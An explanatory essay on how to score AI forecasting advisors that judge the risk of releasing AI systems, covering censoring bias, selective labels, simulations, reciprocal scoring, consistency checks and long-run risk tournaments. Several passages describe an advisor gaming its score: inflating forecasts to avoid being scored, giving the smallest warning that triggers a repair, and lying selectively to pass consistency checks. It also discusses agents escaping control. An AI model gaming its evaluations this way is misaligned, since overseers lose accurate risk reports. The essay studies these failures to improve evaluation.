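Most developers release systems throughout the year, which makes the bias harder to notice. Suppose a developer releases 100 systems at the start of every month, each with a 5% chance of an incident in its first twelve months, and scores the advisor's forecasts after 15 months. The first 400 systems have completed their twelve months, with about 20 incidents. The other 1,100 are younger, and about 27 of them have already had an incident, so their questions have resolved as "yes". The resolved questions therefore cover about 47 systems with an incident and 380 without, which makes the incident rate appear to be 11%. An advisor who accurately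 forecast 5% seems to have underestimated the risk by half.

The simplest remedy is to fix the scoring date in advance and count a question only after its whole window, plus some allowance for late discovery, has passed. In this example, the scorer would use the first 400 deployments and get the right rate of 5%. The developer can also ask for separate probabilities at three, six and twelve months. At month three, every three-month question can be scored, so the developer gets some early feedback without the bias.

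*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use when a trial ends before every patient has recovered or died, makes use of the open cases too. For each month of a system's life, the scorer counts the systems that entered that month without an incident, n, and how many of those then had one, d. The estimated chance of an incident within a year is

1 − (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) ⋯ (1 − d₁₂/n₁₂).

With monthly releases, nearly 1,500 systems provide evidence about the first month of life, and about 400 provide evidence about the twelfth. Each ratio is about 0.4%, and the formula gives 5%. The formula uses all 47 or so incidents, while completed windows include only 20. How well a record can separate two advisors depends mainly on the number of incidents.

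Scoring individual forecasts this way requires the advisor to specify how the risk is spread over time. If the advisor gave a 2% chance of an incident by month three and none has happened by then, the scorer can record a log loss of −ln(0.98), or about 0.02, for those three months and leave the rest of the forecast unscored for now.

If all the systems were released together three months ago, no one has data on month four, so the scorer would have to assume that incidents continue at the same rate. That assumption would overestimate the risk if the worst bugs show up early, and underestimate it if attackers need time to learn a system's weaknesses. Survival analysis also assumes that systems drop out of observation for reasons unrelated to their risk. If a developer withdraws a system because it has started to look dangerous, this assumption fails, and the remaining systems will make the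 estimate too low.

The developer may have stopped using an advisor by the time its forecasts can be scored. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models in OpenAI's July tests, and by early September the company had begun to deploy GPT-6 Astra. A twelve-month question put to an advisor built on the older model would resolve long after that. The developer could keep the old advisor, which would have a known record but might not understand newer systems, or switch to a better model and rely on its predecessor's record. Shorter forecast windows reduce this problem but miss harms that develop slowly.

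### The systems that never get released

When an advisor's warning stops a release, waiting longer won't show whether the system would have caused an incident. Suppose an advisor assesses 100 systems and calls ten of them dangerous. The developer withholds those ten and releases the other 90, two of which cause incidents. Releasing all 100 would have led to incidents from two systems if every warning was wrong and from twelve if every warning was right, but the record is the same either way.

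Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their main example. A court can observe whether a defendant reoffends or misses a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant, so nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. The outcomes of released defendants with similar records may be a poor substitute, because judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves in court, and may have detained people for those reasons. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it used the outcomes of released systems to estimate those of similar withheld ones, because the withheld systems may differ in whatever worried the advisor.

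They proposed a way around this, called contraction, that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a developer has two release boards and assigns systems to them at random. Out of 100 systems each, the lenient board releases 98 and the strict board releases 90. The scorer takes the lenient board's 98 releases, removes the eight that the advisor rated most dangerous, and counts the incidents among the other 90. If those 90 had two incidents and the strict board's 90 had four, the advisor seems better than the strict board at choosing what to withhold, though with numbers this small the difference could easily be luck. The method can't test the advisor on the two systems that even the lenient board withheld, which are likely to have the most alarming forecasts.

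Selective labels also let the advisor protect its record. If the developer withholds every system with a forecast above 20%, the advisor can avoid being scored on any difficult case by giving it a forecast above 20%.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also lead the developer to fix the system and release it. Suppose the advisor correctly says that a system has a 30% chance of causing an incident. The developer repairs the fault, which reduces the risk to 3%, and nothing goes wrong. The advisor gets a Brier score of 0.09, while a rival that missed the fault and said 3% gets a better score of 0.0009. After many such repairs, the advisor would seem to exaggerate risks tenfold, even though its warnings made the systems safer.

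In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied predictions that influence their own outcomes. They call a prediction rule *performatively stable* if it is the best rule for the outcomes that result from using it. Suppose the developer puts more effort into safety when the forecast is higher, so that a forecast f leads to a risk of 0.30 − 0.5f. A forecast of 20% is then stable, because it leads to a risk of 20%. An advisor that started at 30% and kept resetting its forecast to the latest incident rate would move to 15%, then 22.5%, then about 19%, and settle at 20%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't react too strongly to the predictions.

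A release threshold can violate that condition. Suppose a system has a 30% risk, and the developer will repair it, reducing the risk to 3%, only if the forecast is above 10%. No forecast can be correct, because any forecast above 10% leads to a risk of 3% and any other forecast leaves the risk at 30%.

The Brier score no longer rewards honesty in this case. If the advisor reports the 30% risk it sees in the unrepaired system, its expected score is 0.102. If it reports just over 10%, the developer still makes the repair, and the expected score improves to about 0.034. The advisor therefore does best by giving the smallest warning that will trigger a repair. Anyone using the forecasts to decide which repairs are most urgent would then find every dangerous system listed at just over 10%.

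To score the original warning fairly, the developer has to specify which system the forecast is about. An independent tester might be able to confirm that the fault existed before the repair. That would show that the advisor found a real fault, but not whether the chance of an incident was 30% or 3%.

### Asking "what if we released it anyway?"

One remedy is to ask the advisor for *conditional forecasts*, which give one probability of an incident if the developer releases the system unchanged and another if the developer repairs it first. The scorer uses only the forecast whose condition came true. This solves the problem of the repaired system, because the advisor can say 30% without the repair and 3% with it. If the developer makes the repair, the advisor is scored on the 3%, though the 30% forecast still goes unscored.

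A conditional forecast can also be accurate when the condition doesn't cause the outcome, because the condition is evidence about the circumstances that led to it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates this with elections. If one party tends to win when the economy is already bad, "the economy will be bad if they win" can be an accurate forecast even if their policies do no damage.

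The decision to release an AI system is also evidence about its risk. Suppose 20% of systems have a serious flaw, and a flawed system has a 50% chance of causing an incident, while the others have none. The risk of releasing a system chosen at random is 10%. But the developer first runs an audit that catches 90% of the flaws, and withholds any system that fails. Of every 100 systems, it releases 80 sound ones and two flawed ones, so the risk for a released system is about 1.2%. An advisor that is asked before the audit for the chance of an incident "if we release this system" should answer 1.2%, and the incident rate among released systems will match that forecast. If the developer mistakes that number for the risk of releasing the system whatever the audit finds, it might decide that the audit is unnecessary.

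Alexander describes a possible solution, which is to add the relevant background facts to the condition. AI forecasters can answer far more of these questions than people can, so they could cover even the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no facts. At least one company tries something similar, but there are no studies of how well it works. In the audit example, the developer could ask for the risk if the system passes the audit and the risk if it fails but is released anyway. The correct answers are 1.2% and 50%. But the developer never releases a system that fails, so nobody will ever score the second answer.

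AI advisors may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Alexander says that the Forecasting Research Institute found this about a year earlier, and that experts there expect gradual improvement. Researchers can at least test this skill in simulated worlds, where they can replay a situation with a different decision.

A developer could release some flagged systems at random. If it released two of the ten and counted each five times, the record would give an unbiased but very noisy estimate for all ten. Random release could be acceptable when the worst outcome is a mistaken refund.

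### Limited releases

A developer can limit the possible harm from a system by releasing it to only a few users. According to OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), OpenAI initially gave only selected organisations access to that model. A limited release produces outcomes that could not be observed under a complete ban. If a warning predicts frequent incidents, these outcomes can quickly show that it was a false alarm.

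A small trial gives much less information about rarer incidents. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of causing at least one incident in a year of full use, and the risk is proportional to use. If 1% of users try it for one month, they account for 1/1,200 of a full year's use, and the chance of an incident during the trial is about 0.03%. If 10% of users try it for three months, the chance is about 0.9%. In either case, the trial will almost certainly pass without an incident, whether the warning was right or wrong. The first users may also be unusually careful, and a developer that has just received a warning will probably watch them closely, which makes a trial without incidents even less informative.

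Neither remedy can test a warning of catastrophe. A conditional forecast would resolve only if the developer released the system despite the warning. If an advisor put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, one release without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against that estimate, since the advisor gave that outcome a 90% chance. Rejecting the estimate at the usual 5% level would take 29 releases without a catastrophe. If the estimate was right, 29 releases would cause about three catastrophes on average, so no responsible developer would run that experiment, whether or not the releases were chosen at random.

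A limited release is safe only if limiting the number of users also limits the harm. In that case, the trial is too small to produce the catastrophe the advisor warned about, so it can't show whether the warning was right. If a few users are enough to cause widespread harm, for instance because a single copy of the system could escape and spread, the trial carries much of the risk of a full release. The attacks on Hugging Face and the Medicare portal both came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, before any release.

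## Can judgments be scored without waiting for the real outcome?

A developer that can't wait for an outcome, or can't risk letting it happen, can test its advisor by other means. A simulated world is the closest substitute for a track record, because the developer can run the simulation as many times as it likes.

### A city with a thousand futures

Lee and colleagues built the rare-event part of *ForecastBench-Sim* on Micropolis, the open-source version of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. They run one of 15 cities without a mayor, pause it after 20 or 30 game years, and write a report on its population, traffic, pollution and past disasters. A language model reads the report and forecasts events over the next three to ten game years, such as an earthquake or a nuclear meltdown. The researchers also run 1,000 replays, each with different random numbers. If a meltdown happens in 12 of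 them, they take its true probability to be 1.2%.

In the version they released in June 2026, Lee and colleagues ran each world forward only once. That gives quick answers, but a single outcome is weak evidence about a small probability, in a game as in real life. With 1,000 replays, one question is enough to show that a forecast of 5% was too high, because we would expect about 50 meltdowns at that rate and only 12 occurred.

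They tested 24 models on 940 tail questions about the cities and 300 about the strategy game FreeCiv. The table gives excess log scores in bits (base-2 logarithms).

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Score for always answering 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Best model's score | 0.048 | 0.151 |
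| Base rate's score | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

The base rate is how often the same kind of event happened in the other cities or games. Every model overestimated the probability of rare events, and none beat a constant forecast of 5%. More capable models made smaller overestimates in the city simulator.

The comparison with 5% is a little unfair, since that forecaster knows every question in the set has a true probability of 5% or less. Choosing questions by their true probability also makes honest forecasts look too high. Suppose half of the cities have a 1% chance of a flood and half have a 21% chance, and the reports don't reveal which is which. The best answer is 11% for every city. If the scorer keeps only the questions with a true probability of 5% or less, the 11% forecast looks eleven times too high, although it was calibrated across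 all the cities.

Something like this happened in the strategy game, where even the base-rate forecast averaged 17% on the tail questions. The replays started from the complete saved game, but the models were given only a partial report, so some of the models' error was unavoidable. The results therefore don't show that an advisor would overestimate rare harms by the same factor in a real record, where nobody can select questions by their true probability.

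### Skill, or a habit of giving small numbers?

The low forecasts that helped nine models beat the base rate in the strategy game were part of a general tendency to forecast low. Ranking the 24 models by their average forecast on rare events gives almost the same order as ranking them by their average forecast on ordinary questions (true probabilities between 5% and 95%), with a correlation of 0.94.

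Lee and colleagues also included 50 events with true probabilities of at least 95%. The table gives three models' ranks for accuracy on each set.

| Model | Rare events | Ordinary questions | Near-certain events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1st | 22nd | 21st |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2nd | 23rd | 24th |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18th | 1st | 1st |

GPT-5 Nano scores among the best models on rare events but poorly on likely ones. Across all the models, those that ranked higher for accuracy on rare questions tended to rank lower on ordinary ones (a correlation of −0.70). The forecasts on ordinary questions correlated only weakly with the truth (0.19, against 0.47 for the base rate). When a model can't tell likely events from unlikely ones, its score depends mostly on how high its forecasts usually are.

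The city simulator results are more encouraging, because models that did well on rare questions also tended to do well on ordinary ones. The ranks that Lee and colleagues list for the two sets have a correlation of about +0.76, which a habit of giving small numbers can't explain. A developer who tests an advisor on simulated rare events should therefore include ordinary and near-certain events too, and be suspicious if the advisor does well only on the rare ones.

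### How rare can a simulated event be?

A thousand replays can't measure very small probabilities. If an event happens in one replay out of 1,000, its true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180. Another 826 city questions concerned events that never happened in the replays. Lee and colleagues left these out of the tail set, although some may have probabilities around 1 in 10,000, the size of the catastrophe estimate in the running example. They also raised any forecast below 0.001 to 0.001 before calculating the log score.

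More computing would fix much of this. To estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 20%, a developer would need roughly 100 occurrences, which would take about a million replays. A replay of ten game years takes about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so a million would take about 31 hours for each paused city. At 1,000 releases a year, a million real deployments would take a thousand years.

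The rules of the game Micropolis are fixed, and computing can't remove that limitation. The game has a short list of possible disasters, each with a programmed cause or rate, and the models have probably seen descriptions of it in training. An AI catastrophe could happen in a way that nobody thought to program. A good score shows that an advisor can turn a description and some familiar rules into a sensible small probability, but it is weak evidence of whether the advisor would notice a danger missing from the rules.

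Lee and colleagues also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting, which may have hurt their performance. When they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 ordinary strategy-game questions, five improved, but all seven still did worse than they would have by always answering 50%. They did not repeat this check for rare events.

Some evidence suggests that the simulations measure something relevant to real forecasting. A combined score from the city game, the strategy game and a disease simulator ranks models much as two real-world forecasting leaderboards do, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86, but its correlation with a third is only 0.37. After Lee and colleagues controlled for the models' general capability, none of the three relationships was clearly different from zero. A developer who already knows how capable a model is might therefore learn little more from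 its combined score.

### Playing both branches

Simulations are especially useful for conditional forecasts, because a developer can play out both decisions, including the one it would never make in reality.

The disease simulator does this with an epidemic among 5,000 people. The models forecast new infections with and without a vaccination campaign on day 21 that reaches 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. All 23 models with complete answers beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them did better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccine forecasts, which shows that they were taking the campaign into account.

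The strategy game tested a harder skill, which was revising a forecast in light of new information. After a model had answered a question, Lee and colleagues revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, for instance that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked the question again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. Across all 400 cases, models moved their forecasts by about 17 percentage points on average, while the true probability changed by an average of about seven. Only seven of the 24 models improved their scores by updating, and none beat a forecast that used the base rate and ignored the new fact.

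An advisor with the same weakness would raise its estimate after a failed audit, as it should, but the new estimate might be no more accurate than the old one. This would be a serious problem for a developer that compares the estimate with a threshold.

### Predicting the other forecasters

No simulation can settle a question such as "Will AI cause human extinction this century?" *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers instead. The organiser recruits people with good track records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The intuition, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the natural way to match them is to do the same.

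Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can agree on an answer that none of them worked hard to find. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three choose the same answer, none of them gains by changing it. The first two answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the serious modelling, and expects any careful forecaster to reach the same result.

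To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another for matching a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A third group could win prizes only by lottery. The first two groups' central forecasts were about equally accurate, and both beat the third group's. When the whole range of each forecast was scored, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the group rewarded for matching the panel did worse than the group rewarded for accuracy by a small but statistically significant margin, which suggests some caution in using the method to forecast extreme outcomes.

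None of the ten questions was about a rare event. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so the people predicting their answers had good reason to expect those answers to be accurate. On a question about extinction, neither group can expect a reward for being right, so the experiment did not test the most important case.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy.

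Their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams could agree about policies without understanding how the pandemic would develop. In a survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs, though they put the average difference at only about 15%.

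### When everyone has seen the same number

Reciprocal scoring has a further problem if a well-known estimate already exists. Karger and colleagues model a forecaster who loses

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)²

plus the cost of doing research. Here f is the forecast, θ the truth and f̄ the average of everyone's forecasts, while α measures how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π the size of the prize for agreement. If each forecaster has only their own unbiased evidence, their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about the others, and they report it.

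Now add a published estimate that everybody has read. Let a be its precision (how informative it is) and b the precision of each forecaster's own evidence. If r = π/(α + π) is the share of the motivation that comes from agreement, the equilibrium weight on a forecaster's own evidence is

(1 − r)b / (a + (1 − r)b).

When the published estimate and the private evidence are equally informative, an honest forecaster gives each a weight of 50%. If nine-tenths of a forecaster's motivation comes from a prize for agreement, the weight on private evidence falls to 9%. A forecaster who cares only about the prize ignores their own evidence and repeats the published number.

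A panel on extinction risk would face this problem from the start, because the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has already published medians for such questions. A new panel could agree closely with those medians without providing independent support for them. Forecasters would also have less reason to do research, since new findings would mostly lead them away from the number that scores well.

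AI advisors that are copies of one model add another difficulty, because the theory assumes that each forecaster draws independent evidence. Karger and colleagues argue that a large team is unlikely to miss an obscure but useful article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But 50 copies of a model might all find it or all miss it, and then the chance that they all miss it is 90%.

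Copies of a model can also agree closely while all being wrong. Suppose each copy's estimate of a risk is typically off by a factor of ten, and the errors, measured as ratios, have a correlation of 0.9 between copies. If a developer splits 50 copies into two panels and takes the geometric mean of each panel's estimates, the two results will typically differ by about 20%, but both will be off by a factor of about nine in the same direction. Using models from different companies would help only to the extent that their training data and methods differ.

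Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for choosing forecasters than for settling a question. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, separating consistent skill from luck takes about 100 questions, and the original Good Judgment Project spent nine months building such track records. Comparing people's answers with those of other forecasters might identify good candidates sooner, and the organiser can still check their answers against outcomes later.

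### Answers that contradict each other

A developer can also find some errors without knowing outcomes or consulting other forecasters. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. If the same model gives Argentina less than a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two answers is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

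The same method works for catastrophes. Suppose an advisor estimates a 1% chance that a system will escape its developer's control, a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe overall. The first two estimates imply an overall risk of at least 1 in 2,000, five times the third, so the developer can tell that at least one of the estimates is wrong without waiting for anything to go wrong.

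When Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4, which was then new, 11% of its answers to pairs of opposite questions were inconsistent by more than 20 percentage points. For conditional probabilities, 59% of its answers exceeded a similar threshold for inconsistency. Telling the model to consider the opposite question first reduced the failure rate for opposite questions to 3%, but raised the rates for reworded questions and conditional probabilities.

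A system with an excellent record can still make contradictory judgments. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human, sometimes changed its estimate of a player's winning chances by as much as 69% when Fluri and colleagues rotated or mirrored the board, which should make no difference. Large contradictions were rare, but a search designed to find them turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling did. A developer checking an advisor on catastrophes should probably use a similar search rather than rely on a random sample of questions.

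Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure a contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives both major US parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can bet against both and profit whichever one wins. For an event and its opposite, with forecasts f and g, the guaranteed profit in their version of the market is

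−2 ln(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g)).

This is zero when f + g = 1. It is about 0.04 for the two 60% forecasts, and a forecaster fails the check at 0.01 or more.

That threshold is too lenient for rare events. If an advisor puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and the chance of no catastrophe at 99.99%, the risks implied by its two answers differ by a factor of ten. But the guaranteed profit is only about 0.0005, so the advisor passes easily. An advisor that implied a risk of 1 in 10,000 in one answer would fail only if it gave about 1.2% or more in the other. A developer who wants to check catastrophe estimates should compare the ratio of the two risks or set a much lower threshold.

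Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models with ten kinds of consistency check on questions that had already resolved. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, while other checks provided little information. The questions used to calculate these correlations all resolved within a few months. They hope the relationship also holds over longer periods, and have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

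They also tried adjusting a model's forecasts to remove the contradictions. The adjusted forecasts passed the checks used to adjust them, but did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Consistency seems to be a sign of good forecasting, but it stops being a useful sign once someone optimises for it.

A forecaster can also be consistent but wrong. If the advisor in the escape example changed its 1% to 0.2%, its three answers would be consistent, whatever the true risk was. An advisor that always answers "never" does even better on consistency, because probabilities of zero satisfy every rule about catastrophes. Fluri and colleagues warn that passing simple checks isn't enough reason to trust a model completely.

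Consistency checks make it harder for an advisor to understate only its catastrophe estimate. To stay consistent, it would also have to lower its estimate of either the chance of an escape or the chance of catastrophe after one. A careful liar would lower only the second, because that would probably never hurt its score, while lowering the first could hurt it on questions that resolve.

### Earlier events that should change the estimate

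If an escape would make catastrophe much more likely, a developer can learn about the risk by watching for escapes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* (2024) develop this idea using questions about earlier events, chosen because the answers would substantially change a forecast of some long-run outcome.

Suppose an advisor puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1%. One possible indicator is whether, by the end of next year, an AI agent will keep itself running on outside servers for a week without its developer's knowledge. The advisor gives this a 10% chance and says the risk of catastrophe would rise to 5.5% if it happened and fall to 0.5% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent because 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%.

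Another indicator is whether some developer will report a new escape from a test environment. The advisor gives this a 50% chance, but a yes would raise the risk of catastrophe only to 1.1%, and a no would lower it only to 0.9%. Knowing the answer to the first question would improve the expected log score on catastrophe by about 0.0064, compared with 0.00005 for the second. The first is more than 100 times as informative, even though the second has a much more uncertain answer and would probably interest forecasters more.

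Indicators can also help settle disagreements. Suppose two advisors agree that a catastrophe can happen only after an agent has hidden on outside servers, and that 5% of such cases would lead to one. The first thinks there is a 20% chance of a case each year, which makes the annual risk of catastrophe 1%. The second thinks the chance is 0.2%, which makes the risk 0.01%. Ten years without a case would be about nine times as likely if the second advisor was right than if the first was. If the developer watched only for catastrophes, it would need about 220 years without one to get evidence that strong.

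This works because the advisors agree about the 5%. If they agreed about the indicator and disagreed about what would follow, the indicator's outcome would not favour either of them. It is also hard to know whether an indicator is related to catastrophe. If hidden agents have nothing to do with catastrophe, a year with no sign of them would lead the advisor in the first example to halve its estimate for no reason. Choosing an indicator requires judging how far a new fact should move a forecast, and the models in the strategy game did this poorly.

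*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) suggests judging which questions are informative by reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what others will say about those questions. This would at least give forecasters a reason to think carefully about how the questions relate to a catastrophe. But if they all share a mistaken theory of how a catastrophe would begin, they will agree on the wrong indicators, and they will all be reassured when a year passes without them.

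## Does skill on ordinary questions carry over to rare and long-run ones?

It is unclear whether an AI system's skill on ordinary forecasting questions, such as those about elections and interest rates, carries over to catastrophes. AI systems with excellent records on ordinary questions now exist, and a developer would find it much easier to pick one and assume that its skill carries over than to set up simulations, panels or indicators. Most of the evidence on whether that assumption holds comes from human forecasters.

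### About as good as the best humans

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. A test for a difference between this system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. High p-values mean only that the data don't show a clear difference between the forecasters, which is why the institute calls parity only likely.

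Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although they normally discuss questions in teams, which usually do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is a good one. Because the AI systems answered later questions, nobody can compare them with the superforecasters on the same questions, and ForecastBench has to adjust statistically for how hard each set was. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

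Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares its professional forecasters with AI systems ("bots") every season. The table gives the average score of a team of the best bots relative to a team of professionals, in points per question.

| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
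| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026) published the last of these results on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. That result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points, so the bots could easily have been slightly better. For the spring, Metaculus gave a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer. The near-tie applies only to the best AI systems, since a team of all 274 bots did 12 points worse than the professionals.

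de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describes a change of mind. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. (De Neufville has been working with an AI forecasting company.) In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup.

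It no longer matters much to a developer whether people or AI systems are slightly ahead on questions like these. Alexander thinks the important thing now is how quickly their skill declines on other kinds of question.

### What the market price is worth

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and forecasters see the market's probability from ten days before their answers are due. A forecaster could therefore do quite well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what this strategy would score on the benchmark's scale, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

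| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price than by using their own judgment, and without the price they did little better than always answering 50%. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. This standard was demanding because the price was ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. Superforecasters and Cassi's system beat it in tests without the correction. Omitting the correction seems fair for these two because other people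 had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

Good Judgment notes that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. It also describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Dominus warns that a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecast would often be close too. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

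An AI advisor judging an unreleased system will usually have no market price to start from, so the relevant score is the one without the price. Nobody has run Cassi's system and other outside entries both ways. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. On those questions, forecasters didn't have to work out that an event was very unlikely, which is the hard part of estimating a rare harm.

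Market prices can also be consistently too high or too low. Blizovsky (2026), in *A study from Tel Aviv University*, reports in Hebrew on an analysis of 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms, covering 12 subjects over a decade. On average, the probabilities were close to what happened, but they were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections.

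Errors like these can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on each of 500 questions about conflict and 500 about elections, and 75 of the conflict questions and 125 of the election questions resolve as yes. The overall rate is 20%, which matches the forecasts, although they were five percentage points too high on conflict and five too low on elections. An advisor could likewise be well calibrated on world affairs as a whole but badly calibrated on AI.

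### A tournament about human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test of whether short-run forecasting skill carries over to long-run risk. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and experts forecast, discuss and try to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and others concerned the risk of extinction by 2100.

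The table gives each group's median forecasts of long-run risk, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and its follow-up on AI. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
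| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' accuracy on those questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were also about equally accurate in the short run, so short-run accuracy doesn't help choose between the risk estimates of 6% and 1%.

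Individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Part of the explanation, according to the institute, is that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that changed slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

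On the questions about AI, the unlikely outcomes did happen. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to four results that AI systems achieved. The first three are results on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
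| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depended on the same fast progress in AI. If they count as one event, the experts gave it only two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, that ratio would be about 65 for the whole set.

The experts also did worse than superforecasters where technology fell short of expectations. The median expert forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with 0.32 million for superforecasters, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen too. Different experts answered the AI and climate questions, but both groups expected faster technical change than superforecasters did. The AI experts' better forecasts on AI may partly reflect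 experts' optimism about their own fields, which happened to be justified for AI.

### What a correlation of zero can mean

The tournament compared participants' short-run accuracy with how high their risk estimates were. It couldn't test whether people who were more accurate on short-run questions were also more accurate on long-run ones, because nobody knows which long-run estimates are right. Its results therefore don't show that forecasting skill fails to transfer to long-run questions.

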